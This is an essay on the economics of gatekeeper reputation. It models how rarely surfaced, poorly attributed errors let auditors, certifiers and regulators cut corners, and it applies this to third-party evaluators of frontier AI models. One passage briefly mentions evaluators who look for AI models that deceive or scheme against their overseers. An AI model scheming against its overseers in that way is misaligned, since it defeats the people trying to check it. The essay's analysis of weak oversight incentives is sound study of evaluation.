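# Why reputation fails to discipline gatekeepers whose errors stay hidden or cannot be traced to them

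## What gatekeepers do and how reputation is supposed to keep them honest

A gatekeeper is an outside party whose approval or report others rely on before they buy, invest in or deploy something. The usual example is the financial auditor. US law requires public companies to file financial statements audited by an independent accountant, and investors, who don't see the company's books, read the auditor's opinion instead. Although the company hires the auditor, the auditor also owes a duty to people outside the company. *Differentiating Gatekeepers* (Laby, 2006) cites a 1984 Supreme Court ruling that called this a "public watchdog" function and contrasted it with a lawyer's job of presenting the client's case in the best light.

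Product certifiers do similar work for physical goods. Underwriters Laboratories, an American firm founded in 1894, tests products for safety and lets manufacturers put its UL mark on those that pass. Few people who buy these products know what the tests were. Jonathan Barnett's *Intermediaries Revisited* (2012) reports that in 2009 the firm tested almost 90,000 products and its mark went on 20 billion items from over 66,000 manufacturers.

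Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, wrote about private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as an accountant who refuses to sign. Other gatekeepers only publish a judgment and leave the decision to their readers. Barnett counts both kinds as gatekeepers. This wider definition is the useful one for artificial intelligence, where the outside organisations that test models generally cannot stop a release.

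### Why anyone believes a gatekeeper

The demand for gatekeepers comes from a problem that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970 with used cars. Buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer what an average car is worth. Owners of better-than-average cars refuse that price and leave the market. The average car is then worth less, so buyers lower their offers and the next-best cars leave too, until only the "lemons" remain. A trustworthy inspector would prevent this by telling buyers which cars are good. But the seller often pays the inspector, so the buyer needs a reason to trust the inspector.

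The standard reason for expecting gatekeepers to be honest dates from the 1980s, and Gilson and Kraakman's *The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency* (1984) did much to popularize it among legal scholars. The paper used the term "reputational intermediaries" for the established banks, accounting firms and law firms that vouch for companies investors do not know. An unknown company may sell shares only once, so it might profit from lying. Its auditor has many other clients and expects to be in business for decades. Those clients pay because investors believe the auditor, so if investors catch it passing false accounts for one client, its word loses value for all of them. The auditor would therefore be foolish to risk its name for one fee. A chapter on accounting firms in Jonathan Macey's *The Death of Corporate Reputation* describes the arrangement as renting a reputation, in which the client borrows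 more cheaply because of the auditor's name and the auditor can charge up to the amount the client saves.

Partnoy's *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001) uses a numerical example to show why a gatekeeper might overstate the value of a client's securities. A company sells securities worth $50 each, but buyers do not believe its account of them. They will pay $50 if a gatekeeper they trust confirms the value. If the securities are worth only $25 and the gatekeeper still vouches for $50, buyers pay twice what the securities are worth, and the gatekeeper may collect a higher fee or more work from a grateful client. Partnoy weighs that gain against the long-term loss of reputation, which occurs only if investors realise that the gatekeeper overstated the value.

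American judges have decided cases on this argument. Barnett lists federal rulings, including *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990), that dismissed claims that auditors had aided a client's fraud. The courts reasoned that a firm with many clients would have had no sensible reason to help one of them cheat. In a case that the Journal of Accountancy (1998) reported, the judge reasoned that it would be irrational for an auditor to condone fraud to keep an ordinary fee, because it could lose its reputation and licence and have to pay damages.

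The reputational penalty is the future income or standing that a gatekeeper loses because others learn of its error. Fines, damages and a revoked licence are different, because a court or regulator imposes them and they can hurt a gatekeeper even when its customers are indifferent. There is some reason to think these legal penalties matter. Coffee argues in *Understanding Enron* that during the 1990s the liability a gatekeeper could expect for going along with a client's misbehaviour fell while the benefits rose, and that companies then had to correct their published earnings more often. If reputation alone had been enough, lower liability should have changed little. The test is imperfect because the rewards for going along rose at the same time.

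### Two errors, and the chain from error to penalty

A gatekeeper can make two kinds of error. A missed hazard means passing something dangerous, such as giving a clean opinion on false accounts or a safety mark to an appliance that electrocutes its owner. A false alarm means stopping or delaying something safe.

A gatekeeper can make either error without being corrupt. In the classic argument, a gatekeeper decides whether to sell a false approval, but a certifier can also miss a hazard because it ran too few tests or because its staff had come to see things the client's way. Laby objects that the standard model treats the gatekeeper as a calculating individual and leaves out unconscious bias, which Laby expects to be worse among advisers who serve the client's ends than among auditors. So reputation has to make fraud unattractive, and it also has the much harder job of making it worth paying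 for another week of careful work that no client will notice.

For a missed hazard to cost a gatekeeper its reputation, five things have to happen in order:

1. The gatekeeper makes the error.
2. A failure follows. The appliance catches fire or the company collapses.
3. The failure surfaces, so that people outside the gatekeeper learn that something it approved was dangerous.
4. Someone attributes the failure to the particular gatekeeper that should have caught the danger, and does not put it down to the manufacturer, the user or bad luck.
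5. The people who choose gatekeepers care about the error, and can go elsewhere.

If any link breaks, the penalty does not arrive.

A latent hazard, which is a danger that already exists but has not yet caused visible harm and may never do so, breaks the second link. Bad wiring behind a wall can stay there for thirty years without causing harm, then be removed unnoticed when the building is demolished. The inspector who passed it made an error, but that error never appears on the inspector's record.

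Counterfactual harm is harm that would have happened under a different decision, so it is never observed. It breaks the third link, mainly for false alarms. When a certifier refuses a product, the manufacturer's loss is visible immediately, but nobody sees whether the refusal was a mistake because the product never reaches people's homes. This also hurts a gatekeeper that was right, since it cannot show that the product would have caused a fire.

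Diffuse causation breaks the fourth link because when several parties contribute to a failure, no single omission explains it. This is normal in large business deals. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, a law review article on why companies hire several gatekeepers for one transaction, compares them to joint wrongdoers in accident law and argues that each one's power to deter fraud can depend on the others. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor and law firm had both failed to stop its fraudulent use of off-balance-sheet entities, and Barnett adds that the credit rating agencies were slower than the market to register its insolvency. Investors therefore had several gatekeepers to consider when deciding whom to stop trusting.

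The fifth link can fail even when everyone knows exactly who erred. In Barnett's own theory, a new certifier needs years to build a name and users of the established one face switching costs, so the established certifier can let quality slip until leaving becomes worthwhile. Partnoy adds that regulation can create demand for a gatekeeper's approval whatever its reputation, and argues that scholars were too quick to credit reputation for the success of Underwriters Laboratories and the bond rating agencies. A bank can also let investors down and remain popular with the clients who choose it. Looking back after twenty years in *MOME in Hindsight*, Gilson and Kraakman conceded that they had been "too sanguine" about reputational intermediaries. They observed that an investment bank probably cares more about its reputation among the companies that hire it than among the ordinary investors who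 read its analysts' reports.

### Buying something whose quality never shows

Economists call a service with this difficulty a credence good, meaning one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term, adding to a classification that Phillip Nelson had proposed three years earlier. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give examples of Nelson's types: a shopper can inspect clothes before buying (a search good), and learns about a wine by drinking it (an experience good). After a car repair, however, the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part or whether the mechanic fitted one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that this worry remains after the repair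 is done and the bill is paid.

A gatekeeper's approval is often a credence good, meaning that its quality remains hard to judge even after the sale. If an audited company prospers, its investors cannot tell whether the auditor examined the books closely or barely opened them. They learn something only when the company fails, and even then they have to rule out a fraud so well hidden that no reasonable audit would have found it. Partnoy's account of how reputation works as a bond assumes instead that information is hard to get before the sale and easy to get afterwards, which is true of experience goods.

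Barnett concludes that the lemons problem can move from the market for products to the market for certificates. If nobody can tell a careful certifier from a careless one, the careless one copies the careful one's mark at lower cost, and the careful one has less reason to keep spending. Buyers would then need someone to certify the certifiers. Choi (1998), in *Market Lessons for Gatekeepers*, suggested that lawmakers publish certifiers' past history where buyers are uninformed, so that the market can punish poor screening through lower prices. That helps only to the extent that the history includes the errors, and a certifier whose errors all stayed hidden would have an excellent record.

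### Who evaluates frontier AI models

An evaluator is a gatekeeper that tests AI models or reviews a developer's safety claims. Two of the best-known are government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Department of Commerce. Three others are private. METR is a non-profit that measures how much models can do on their own, Apollo Research looks for models that deceive or scheme against the people overseeing them, and Irregular is a security company whose tests include how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

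These organisations mostly deliver written assessments. Developers receive them, often before release, and may include a summary in the document they publish alongside the model. Some evaluators also publish their own reports. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes such an assessment as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. Developers use these assessments to decide whether their safeguards are sufficient and to fix weak ones, governments use them to anticipate risks, and the public gets an independent check on what companies say about their own models.

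Testing is done in tiers. Automated tests can finish within a few days. If they turn up something concerning, evaluators move to a second tier, which adds manual probing and takes one to two weeks. The deepest assessments can take several weeks and use full teams of outside experts, sometimes with trials that measure how much a model helps people with a task. The institute said it was an open question how far less intensive tests can substitute for more intensive ones, since the less intensive tests might produce false negatives. A false negative at the first tier could leave a hazard undetected, because it removes the reason to test further.

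The standard argument does not fit evaluators well. The institute considered the science too young for its tests to certify that a system is safe, so it was not staking its reputation in the way an auditor does when signing an opinion, though readers may still rely on its report. A government body also does not depend on fees from the companies it tests. It could still lose ministers' confidence or a developer's willingness to hand over the next model, but a developer may value an evaluator for reasons that have little to do with how many hazards it catches. Contracts and access also differ, which affects whether anyone could trace an error.

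### The claim and the case against it

The claim to test is that reputation disciplines a gatekeeper only to the extent that its errors come to light and people attribute them to it. Where most missed hazards stay hidden, or the resulting harm has many other possible causes, the reputational penalty will be too weak to make careful work worthwhile for the gatekeeper, however valuable its reputation is.

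Defenders of reputation argue that a gatekeeper has almost nothing to sell except its name. A manufacturer caught with one bad product still has its factories and other products, but an auditor caught passing false accounts has damaged the main thing its clients pay for, and readers may start to doubt every opinion it has ever signed. The gatekeeper also cannot know in advance which of its errors will come out, so it has to guard against all of them. On this view, even a small risk of exposure is enough to keep it honest, because the firm's whole future is at stake. Philip Laskawy, who had recently retired as chairman of Ernst & Young, said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms?* that partners would generally never approve something improper for a large fee, because the firm's reputation was too important.

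This reply is strongest against a single corrupt bargain, where a gatekeeper would risk its whole reputation for one fee, and weaker against routine corner-cutting. A gatekeeper that trims its testing saves money on every job, and most of those jobs would have turned out fine anyway. It therefore trades a small chance of a very large loss for a steady saving, and whether the saving outweighs the risk depends on how small that chance is. Direct evidence was slow to come. Gopalan, Nanda and Yerramilli (2011) noted that, despite all the theory about reputation, there was little evidence on whether poor performance harmed financial intermediaries.

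## How the penalty shrinks when errors are seldom seen or traced: formal models

A short calculation gives the chance of exposure at which cutting corners stops being worthwhile. Suppose an inspector is deciding how carefully to do one job. Careless work saves the inspector an amount *c* and raises the chance of missing a hazard by *D*. Only the increase matters, because a careful inspector will miss some hazards too.

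Multiply *D* by *s*, the chance that a missed hazard leads to a visible failure and surfaces. Then multiply by *a*, the chance that people attribute the failure to this inspector once it has surfaced. Exposure may come years later, and a distant loss weighs less than an immediate one, so multiply by a yearly discount factor *d* once for each of the *t* years of delay. Finally, multiply by *L*, the future profit that exposure would destroy. *L* is small if clients don't care about the error or have nowhere else to go. Care pays when

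*D × s × a × dᵗ × L ≥ c*

Suppose carelessness saves a gatekeeper $200,000 but raises the chance of a missed hazard by 10 percentage points, and exposure costs the gatekeeper $20 million. Each row of the table below keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Condition added | Expected loss from carelessness | Does care pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure is certain and immediate | $2,000,000 | Yes |
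| 30% of missed hazards surface | $600,000 | Yes |
| People attribute 30% of those to the inspector | $180,000 | No |
| Exposure takes three years, at a discount factor of 0.9 | about $131,000 | No |

A careless gatekeeper ends up about $69,000 ahead on each job, although the penalty for exposure is a hundred times the saving. This result requires both a low chance that an error surfaces and a low chance that it is traced to the gatekeeper. If errors surfaced 30% of the time but were then always traced, the expected loss after three years would still be about $437,000. Raising either chance from 30% to 46% would also make care worthwhile.

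These are averages over all hazards, and an inspector may not treat all hazards alike. A fault that could kill someone is more likely to surface than one that slightly shortens a product's life, and clients would punish the inspector more for missing it. An inspector could therefore test thoroughly for life-threatening faults and skimp on the rest.

### Where the profit at stake comes from

The condition takes *L* as given. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what market conditions give a firm something to lose. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality and that customers share all their information at no cost. If a firm cheats one customer, all of them know by the next period and never buy from it again.

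Even with such complete exposure, firms in an ordinary competitive market would cheat. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, so an honest firm earns no profit on future sales and loses nothing when its customers leave. Customers can rely on quality only if the price stays far enough above cost that future profits are worth more than the gain from cheating once. Klein and Leffler found the idea in Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because their customers trusted them with precious metals. Fierce competition on fees can therefore remove the penalty for gatekeepers, even when every error becomes public.

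Their footnotes consider cases where customers have less information. If customers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, the whole industry loses sales, and the firm that cheated bears only part of the loss. If news of bad products spreads imperfectly, the price has to be higher still.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also concluded that high-quality goods must sell above cost to stop sellers from cutting quality before buyers catch on. The size of the premium is easy to derive. Let *p* be the price, *C* the cost of careful work, *C₀* the cost of careless work and *r* the interest rate per period. A firm that cheats once and then leaves the market earns *p − C₀*. A firm that stays careful forever earns *p − C* every period, which is worth *(p − C)(1 + r)/r* today. Staying careful is at least as good when

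*p ≥ C + r(C − C₀)*

The premium therefore equals one period's interest on the money that carelessness would save. If an inspector does one job a year, carelessness would save $200,000, and the interest rate is 10%, the premium is $20,000 a job, which a client might well pay.

The premium rises quickly when information gets worse. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro 1980), an earlier version of the article, covers attributes that buyers may never observe, such as safety features. If buyers discover the true quality only with probability *x*, the premium becomes *r/x* times the saving. In the inspection example, carelessness causes an extra missed hazard on 10% of jobs and people trace 9% of those to the inspector, so *x* is 0.9%. The premium is then about $2.2 million a job, eleven times what the care costs. Delay raises the premium less. If every careless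 job were discovered, but only after three years, Shapiro's formula would give a premium of about $66,000.

### Reputation when clients see only noisy results

In these pricing models, a customer who discovers bad quality knows that the firm cheated. A gatekeeper's clients can rarely be that sure, because whether an auditor misses a fraud depends on luck as well as care. Game theorists have studied this situation with a simple repeated game in which a firm works hard or slacks, and each new customer buys its expensive product or its cheap one. When the customer buys the expensive product, the firm earns 2 if it works hard and 3 if it slacks. Customers want the expensive product only if the firm works hard. If the game is played only once, the customer expects the firm to slack and buys the cheap product, and the firm earns 1.

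Suppose customers think there is a small chance, say 1%, that this firm is of a kind that always works hard. An ordinary firm can imitate that kind, and its good results will slowly persuade customers to expect hard work. Fudenberg and Levine's *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) proved that a patient enough firm can earn nearly as much this way as if it had publicly bound itself to work hard. The result holds even though customers never see the firm's effort, but it requires that hard work and slacking produce different patterns of visible results.

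The more alike those patterns are, the more patient the firm must be. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) gives a short proof that limits how long customers can stay sceptical. When customers expect slacking from a firm that is working hard, its results tend to surprise them and shift their beliefs. If they start with a 1% suspicion that the firm always works hard, their total expected surprise cannot exceed 4.6 (minus the natural logarithm of 0.01), however long the game lasts. If they can see effort directly, each period in which they still refuse the expensive product adds at least 0.69 to that total, so on average there can be at most about seven such periods. If they see only a result, which is good two times in three after hard work and one time in three after slacking, each sceptical period may add as little as 0.057, and the limit rises to about 81.

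The limit is much higher for an inspector whose errors rarely surface. Suppose careful work misses a hazard on 5% of jobs and careless work on 15%, and people trace 9% of missed hazards to the inspector. A careful inspector then has a traced failure on 0.45% of jobs and a careless one on 1.35%. With the same payoffs, clients could stay sceptical for about 3,300 jobs. The theorem still holds for firms patient enough to wait, but an inspector who has to cover this year's payroll may not be able to. If no errors surfaced at all, careful and careless inspectors would have identical records, and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

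The guarantee also disappears in a version of the game where customers can decline to buy. Mailath and Samuelson find an outcome in which customers think the firm might be the hard-working kind but still stay away, so the firm earns nothing and nobody learns anything about it. A new certifier with high standards and no clients is in much the same position.

A firm that builds a reputation under noisy monitoring has trouble keeping it. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) showed that customers almost surely end up learning that an ordinary firm is ordinary. When customers are nearly convinced that the firm is better than that, one more result barely changes their minds, so a single lapse does almost no damage to its reputation. The firm therefore starts to lapse, and over many periods its results reveal that it is ordinary. This does not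 happen if customers can observe conduct perfectly, because then one lapse exposes the firm at once.

This result is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's. They work out what a very patient firm earns on average, counting from the start, and a long good period at the beginning can dominate that average. Cripps and colleagues hold the firm's patience fixed and look at what happens eventually. They suggest that a lasting reputation needs some continuing source of doubt about what kind of firm it is, which new management might provide. If a gatekeeper has few visible errors, its exposure could take decades, and in the meantime clients would go on trusting work that had already got worse.

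### When a name for strictness costs business

Unlike the models so far, *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Lévy, 2013) describes a certifier whose profit does not always rise with its reputation. Sellers know whether their product is good. The certifier passes every good product and catches bad ones with some probability, which it can secretly raise or lower at a cost. Good sellers want a certifier that buyers believe, while bad sellers avoid one that is likely to catch them. The certifier charges both the same fee, so its profit is highest when its reputation for accuracy is somewhere in the middle.

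A certifier has reason to become more accurate if buyers consider it sloppy, but less accurate if they consider it highly accurate. In the model, a certifier with a reputation for high accuracy will even spend money to become less accurate. It gains nothing immediately, because sellers pay in advance and the fee doesn't depend on the verdict, but it does so solely to attract more bad sellers later. In the diligence condition, *L* can therefore fall to zero or turn negative.

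Bouvard and Lévy quote two former Moody's executives who described these opposite pressures. Thomas McGuire called preserving the agency's track record "our bread and butter". Mark Froeba said the agencies had deliberately replaced a culture of getting the rating right with one that was "supposed to be 'business-friendly'".

Competition between certifiers can strengthen or weaken their incentive to be accurate. If each seller uses only one certifier, good sellers choose the more accurate one, so accuracy becomes more valuable. If sellers hire several, each certifier's tests add to a bad seller's risk of being caught, so each certifier would prefer to seem more lenient than a monopolist would. Large American corporate bonds are normally rated by more than one agency. In a sample of 8,767 that Bouvard and Lévy cite, both Moody's and S&P had rated 99.5%.

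Buyers in the model later learn both the certifier's verdict and the product's true quality, so every error is seen and traced to the certifier. Exposing errors better would therefore not fix this problem, but a gatekeeper whose business doesn't depend on the firms it judges would avoid it.

### Can a larger penalty make up for rare detection?

Defenders of reputation can accept that rare detection shrinks the expected penalty and reply that a larger loss would make up for it. Ganuza and Gómez (2005), in *Should We Trust the Gatekeepers?*, describe legal scholars who doubt that large audit and law firms need legal liability on top of their valuable reputations.

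In the worked example, that reply succeeds if exposure costs $30.5 million instead of $20 million, and a large audit firm has far more than that to lose. Risk aversion could also make the penalty sufficient if partners weighed the loss about 50% more heavily than the condition does. The condition treats a 1% chance of losing $20 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $200,000, but partners who have most of their wealth in the firm would pay more than that to avoid the risk of ruin. But a partner who will retire before the three years are up may not consider the loss at all.

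The necessary loss grows in inverse proportion to the chance of exposure. If people trace one missed hazard in a hundred, the loss must be $274 million. If they trace one in a thousand, it must be $2.7 billion. A gatekeeper cannot lose more future profit than it was going to earn, so every gatekeeper has a detection rate below which no loss of business can make care worthwhile. Raising its fees would give it more to lose, but Klein and Leffler's condition on the price also requires buyers to find the assured quality worth the extra money.

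Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, derive the same kind of limit for eBay sellers who describe the condition of their own Pokémon cards. In their model, the gain from a false claim rises with the card's value, while the damage from bad feedback depends on the reputation the seller has already built. Lying is profitable above a certain card value, which they call the reputation-collateral bound. They assume that buyers detect every false claim. If buyers detected only 9% of them, the bound would fall to 9% of its former level.

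The model predicts that sellers with better reputations will grade cards themselves up to a higher price before turning to a professional grading company. Kido and Ohtsubo found that pattern in 960,029 listings. It supports the idea that reputation can keep sellers honest only when the stakes are limited, although the listings don't show how often sellers lied. The model also assumes that the grading company never passes a bad card, so it cannot explain why anyone should trust the company.

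Having many clients protects against shirking better than a large reputation alone. *The Value of Delegated Quality Control and Market Size* (Saak, 2016) models a market in which consumers get only a noisy signal of quality after they buy, and an auditor works properly only if its future relationship with the client is valuable enough. In the model, an outside auditor is easier to discipline than the company itself, because an auditor that shirks saves the cost of inspecting but doesn't receive the revenue from selling defective goods. An auditor with more clients also needs a smaller fee from each to stay diligent. It could gain more by neglecting all of them, but consumers would notice more easily.

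In the inspection example, an inspector with one job a year needed a premium of $2.2 million at 10% interest. Suppose instead that the inspector has 100 jobs a year, that every client leaves after a single traced failure, and that there is no delay. Careless work on all 100 jobs would then have about a 60% chance of being exposed within the year, and the necessary premium would fall to roughly $34,000 a job.

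But that figure assumes that careful work never misses anything. With the earlier rates of 5% for careful work and 15% for careless work, a careful inspector with 100 jobs would still have at least one traced failure in 36% of years. If clients left at the first failure, they would regularly put careful inspectors out of business. A careful inspector would then have less future business to protect, and the premium would rise to about $244,000 a job, more than the care costs. Clients could forgive a first failure, but that would also help careless inspectors. A severe penalty works well only if clients can tell negligence from bad luck, and they need more information for that than the fact that a failure happened.

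### How far to rely on the models

The models show that, under their assumptions, valuable reputations and careless work can coexist even when everyone acts rationally. That is enough to refute the courts' reasoning that a firm with a name to protect would have no sensible reason to risk it. The models cannot show that any actual gatekeeper is careless, because that depends on the numbers in the diligence condition. Only records of real errors can show whether *s* is nearer 30% or 3%.

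Several of the models also assume that wrongdoing is discovered. In Klein and Leffler's model, all customers hear about cheating by the next period, and in the model Ganuza and Gómez use to study liability, courts can verify a client's wrongdoing afterwards at no cost. An argument that reputation works well in such a model is therefore of little use for understanding hazards that stay hidden.

The predictions also depend on what clients believe. Mailath and Samuelson point out that in one common approach, where clients agree to punish cheating, reputation matters in some equilibria and not in others. The model does not determine which equilibrium occurs. Adding a small chance that the firm always works hard was meant to solve this, because Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee then holds in every equilibrium.

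Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, showed that this solution can fail completely when clients are even slightly wrong about what a dedicated inspector can achieve. Suppose the best possible inspector has a traced failure on 0.45% of jobs, but clients believe that a dedicated one would have them on only 0.4%. No inspector can match that standard, so over time even the best possible work persuades clients that they are dealing with an ordinary firm. A patient inspector then earns no more than it could if clients had known from the start that it was ordinary, however small the gap between the two rates. The benefit of reputation survives, sometimes in altered form, if some feasible way of working would produce the record that clients expect. Clients who think a good gatekeeper never misses anything could therefore weaken gatekeepers' incentive to do good work.

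## Rare failures, prevented harm and shared blame: what the models add

Clients, like gatekeepers, need errors to be visible. Before clients can reward careful gatekeepers with more business, they have to work out which ones are careful, and that takes a very long record when disasters are rare.

### How long a clean record takes to mean something

Suppose that two evaluators approve AI models for release. One in 200 of the first one's approvals ends in disaster, against one in 50 of the second's. An insurer deals with one of them and has no idea which, so it starts from even odds. An approval that ends well is slightly good news, because it had a 99.5% chance of happening with the better evaluator and a 98% chance with the worse one. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the insurer multiplies its odds by the ratio of those two figures, about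 1.015, after every clean approval. Being 95% sure means odds of 19 to 1, so the number of clean approvals *n* has to satisfy

*(0.995 / 0.98)ⁿ ≥ 19*

That takes 194 clean approvals. If only 30% of disasters surface, the insurer sees a disaster after 0.15% of the better evaluator's approvals and 0.6% of the worse one's, so it needs 652 clean approvals.

| Disasters the insurer can hold against the evaluator | Clean approvals needed | Years at 20 approvals a year |
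|---|---|---|
| All of them | 194 | 10 |
| The 30% that surface | 652 | 33 |
| The 9% that surface and that people trace to the evaluator | 2,179 | 109 |

Over 33 years an evaluator would replace most of its staff and probably all of its tests, so the early part of its record would be about a largely different organisation.

Reputation can guide a client who is less than 95% sure which evaluator is better, but only if the evaluators' records differ. If two evaluators charge the same, the client should pick the one that looks even slightly better. With 20 approvals each, however, there is a 60% chance that neither has a disaster in the first year, and then their records are identical. If 30% of disasters surface, the chance that both records look spotless is 86%.

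A disaster reveals much more about an evaluator than a clean approval does. It is four times as likely to come from the worse evaluator, so one disaster cancels about 91 clean approvals. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, a Nobel lecture on incentive contracts, explains why that ratio matters for pay. In the basic model, the best contract raises or lowers a worker's pay according to how much more likely the result was under hard work than under slacking. An evaluator should therefore get almost no bonus for a clean approval and a real penalty for a disaster. The size of the disaster may be irrelevant, though. Holmström gives the example of a burglary where the householder's precautions affect whether thieves get in but not how much they take. The insurer should then charge the householder a fixed deductible and cover the rest, because the size of the loss reveals nothing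 more about the precautions.

Even the better evaluator has only a 38% chance of getting through 194 approvals without a disaster, so a client who requires a spotless record of that length will usually reject the evaluator it wants.

### Hiding a rare loss behind a good record

So far the two evaluators have differed only in quality. A gatekeeper might also choose the kind of carelessness that shows up least often. Investment funds are the standard example.

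A fund manager with no skill and $100 million of other people's money could make a bet each year that loses everything one time in ten. If the bet is fair, the fund gains about 11% in the other nine cases. A manager who keeps a fifth of any gain makes $2.2 million in each good year, and 59 out of 100 managers who do this will have five good years in a row. Their records will look the same as that of a manager who has the skill to earn 11% a year. One way to make such a bet is to sell options that cause huge losses if the market crashes and otherwise let the fund keep the fee. Marginal Revolution's *Hedge fund wizards* (2008) points out that investors judge a manager by past returns, which don't show the whole range of things that could have happened.

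Young and Foster (2008), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, showed that if a pay scheme has no penalties for poor results, managers without skill can expect to earn as much per dollar managed as the most skilled. Foster and Young, in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010), found that unskilled managers can capture a sizable part of the fees meant for skilled ones even when investors postpone pay, claw back bonuses or impose outright penalties. No pay scheme based on returns alone can separate the two groups. According to the article's abstract, postponed bonuses and clawbacks leave room for gaming unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategies.

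An evaluator that tests for common faults but drops its tests for a rare catastrophe will, in most years, have the same record as one that runs both. This qualifies the earlier point that an inspector has most reason to look for faults that could kill someone. Such faults are likely to surface once they cause harm, but if that happens only once in several decades, the people who dropped the test will probably have moved on by then.

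The comparison makes evaluators look more accountable than they are, because a fund's investors learn about the loss when it comes and know who was managing their money. Foster and Young also proved what managers could get away with but did not show how many try. An evaluator might drop the test for a rare hazard in good faith, because it is expensive and has never found anything.

### Correct warnings leave no evidence

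Clean approvals are weak evidence about an evaluator, but a warning that the developer heeds provides none. Once the developer shelves the model, no disaster follows whether the evaluator was right or wrong, so warnings can build the evaluator's reputation only when somebody ignores them. For a heeded warning, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is exactly 1, and a thousand of them would leave the insurer at even odds.

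Sometimes harm in another country shows what a gatekeeper prevented at home. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for more evidence before approving thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Doctors then linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children there. Without those cases, Kelsey would have remained an official who had held up a popular medicine.

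Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, studied how officials behave when only some of their mistakes provoke a complaint. In the model, an official decides whether a client should get a benefit, such as a medical procedure or an immigration permit. The official gathers information and reaches the right conclusion with probability *q*. The client knows which decision is right, while a superior does not but can investigate and penalise the official for a wrong one.

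The trouble comes from clients who want the benefit whether or not they should have it. A guilty suspect would like to go free as much as an innocent one would. If the official wrongly refuses such clients, they complain, and the superior investigates. If the official wrongly approves them, they keep quiet. An official whose evidence points to refusal will therefore refuse only if

*(1 − q) × (chance of investigation after a complaint) ≤ q × (chance of investigation after an approval)*

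The left side is the official's risk of being caught in a mistake after refusing, and the right side is the same risk after approving. Suppose the official is 70% sure that refusal is correct and the superior investigates every complaint. The official will then refuse only if the superior also investigates at least 43% of approvals, even though nobody has complained about them.

That much checking is expensive. In the version of the model where the cost of investigating rises with the square of its probability, a superior who thought only about correcting mistakes would check 30% of approvals, and the official would give in to the client. In Prendergast's solution, the superior checks more approvals and ignores some justified complaints. For this official, the formulas imply investigating 38% of approvals and 89% of complaints. This makes the official honest, but the superior investigates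 more cases and corrects fewer mistakes.

The same condition applies to an evaluator if the client is a developer and the benefit is a favourable report. A developer whose dangerous model passes has no reason to complain, and may not know that anything is wrong. Suppose every false alarm comes to light, people trace 9% of missed hazards to the evaluator, and both errors harm it equally once exposed. The evaluator would then gain from warning only if it were at least 92% sure of the danger.

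Prevented harm makes this worse. Prendergast assumes that an investigation always reveals who was right, but once a developer has shelved a model, there may be no way to find out. The developer may then hold every warning against the evaluator, including the correct ones. An evaluator that sees an even chance that a danger is real, and would lose $20 million if people traced a missed hazard to it, has an expected loss of $900,000 from staying silent, before any allowance for delay. If the warning would cost it a client worth more than that, it is better off financially staying silent.

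#### Regulators who avoid complaints

Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, reached a similar conclusion about regulators who want to do a good job but also want to look competent. In the model, a regulator decides whether to be tough or generous with an electricity company, and only the company knows its true costs. The company makes clear that it will publicise any mistake that hurts it and say nothing about mistakes in its favour. Able regulators don't mind, because their tough decisions usually turn out to be right, but less able ones can hide their mistakes by being generous.

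Weak regulators don't always hide behind generous decisions. If they did, being tough would prove that a regulator was able, and the weak ones would want to be tough too. Leaver finds that they are generous sometimes and tough at other times, which leaves generous decisions too common but not universal. An evaluator has some of the same protection against being too generous, since its willingness to deliver bad news may itself impress people. But that protection depends on the audience understanding these incentives and seeing the warnings, which a developer may keep private.

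Leaver tested the idea on American state commissions that regulate electricity prices. When a utility's costs fall, the commission should open a review and lower its prices, but leaving them alone is easier. Longer terms of office should make commissioners more willing to open reviews if they mostly worry about their reputation with future employers, but less willing if companies mostly buy them off, because a company would get more for its bribe. Leaver (2007), the working-paper version, estimated that moving from five-year to six-year terms raised the yearly chance of a review by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points where operating costs were lowest and zero where they were highest. Each extra year of tenure was also associated with slightly lower prices for households.

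These results count against simple bribery and fit the idea that commissioners avoid complaints. The evidence is indirect, because Leaver could not observe why any commissioner did not review a utility, and falling costs only suggest that a review was due.

#### Why a drug regulator drifts the other way

In both models officials drift towards the error that nobody reports, which depends on who is watching. When a drug regulator approves a dangerous medicine, patients are injured, their doctors can name the drug and newspapers know which agency approved it. If the regulator takes two extra years over a good medicine, some patients will die in the meantime, but their death certificates will give the disease as the cause. The regulator therefore has reason to be too slow. Patients can change this by making the delay visible, as AIDS activists did when they demonstrated outside the Food and Drug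 Administration in 1988.

For an evaluator of AI models, unlike a drug regulator, delays are usually more visible than missed hazards. The developer has a release date, competitors and a team waiting for the results, so it notices every extra week of testing. People harmed by a missed hazard may not know which model was involved, let alone who tested it. The same wish to avoid criticism that makes a drug regulator slow would push an evaluator towards shorter tests and gentler reports.

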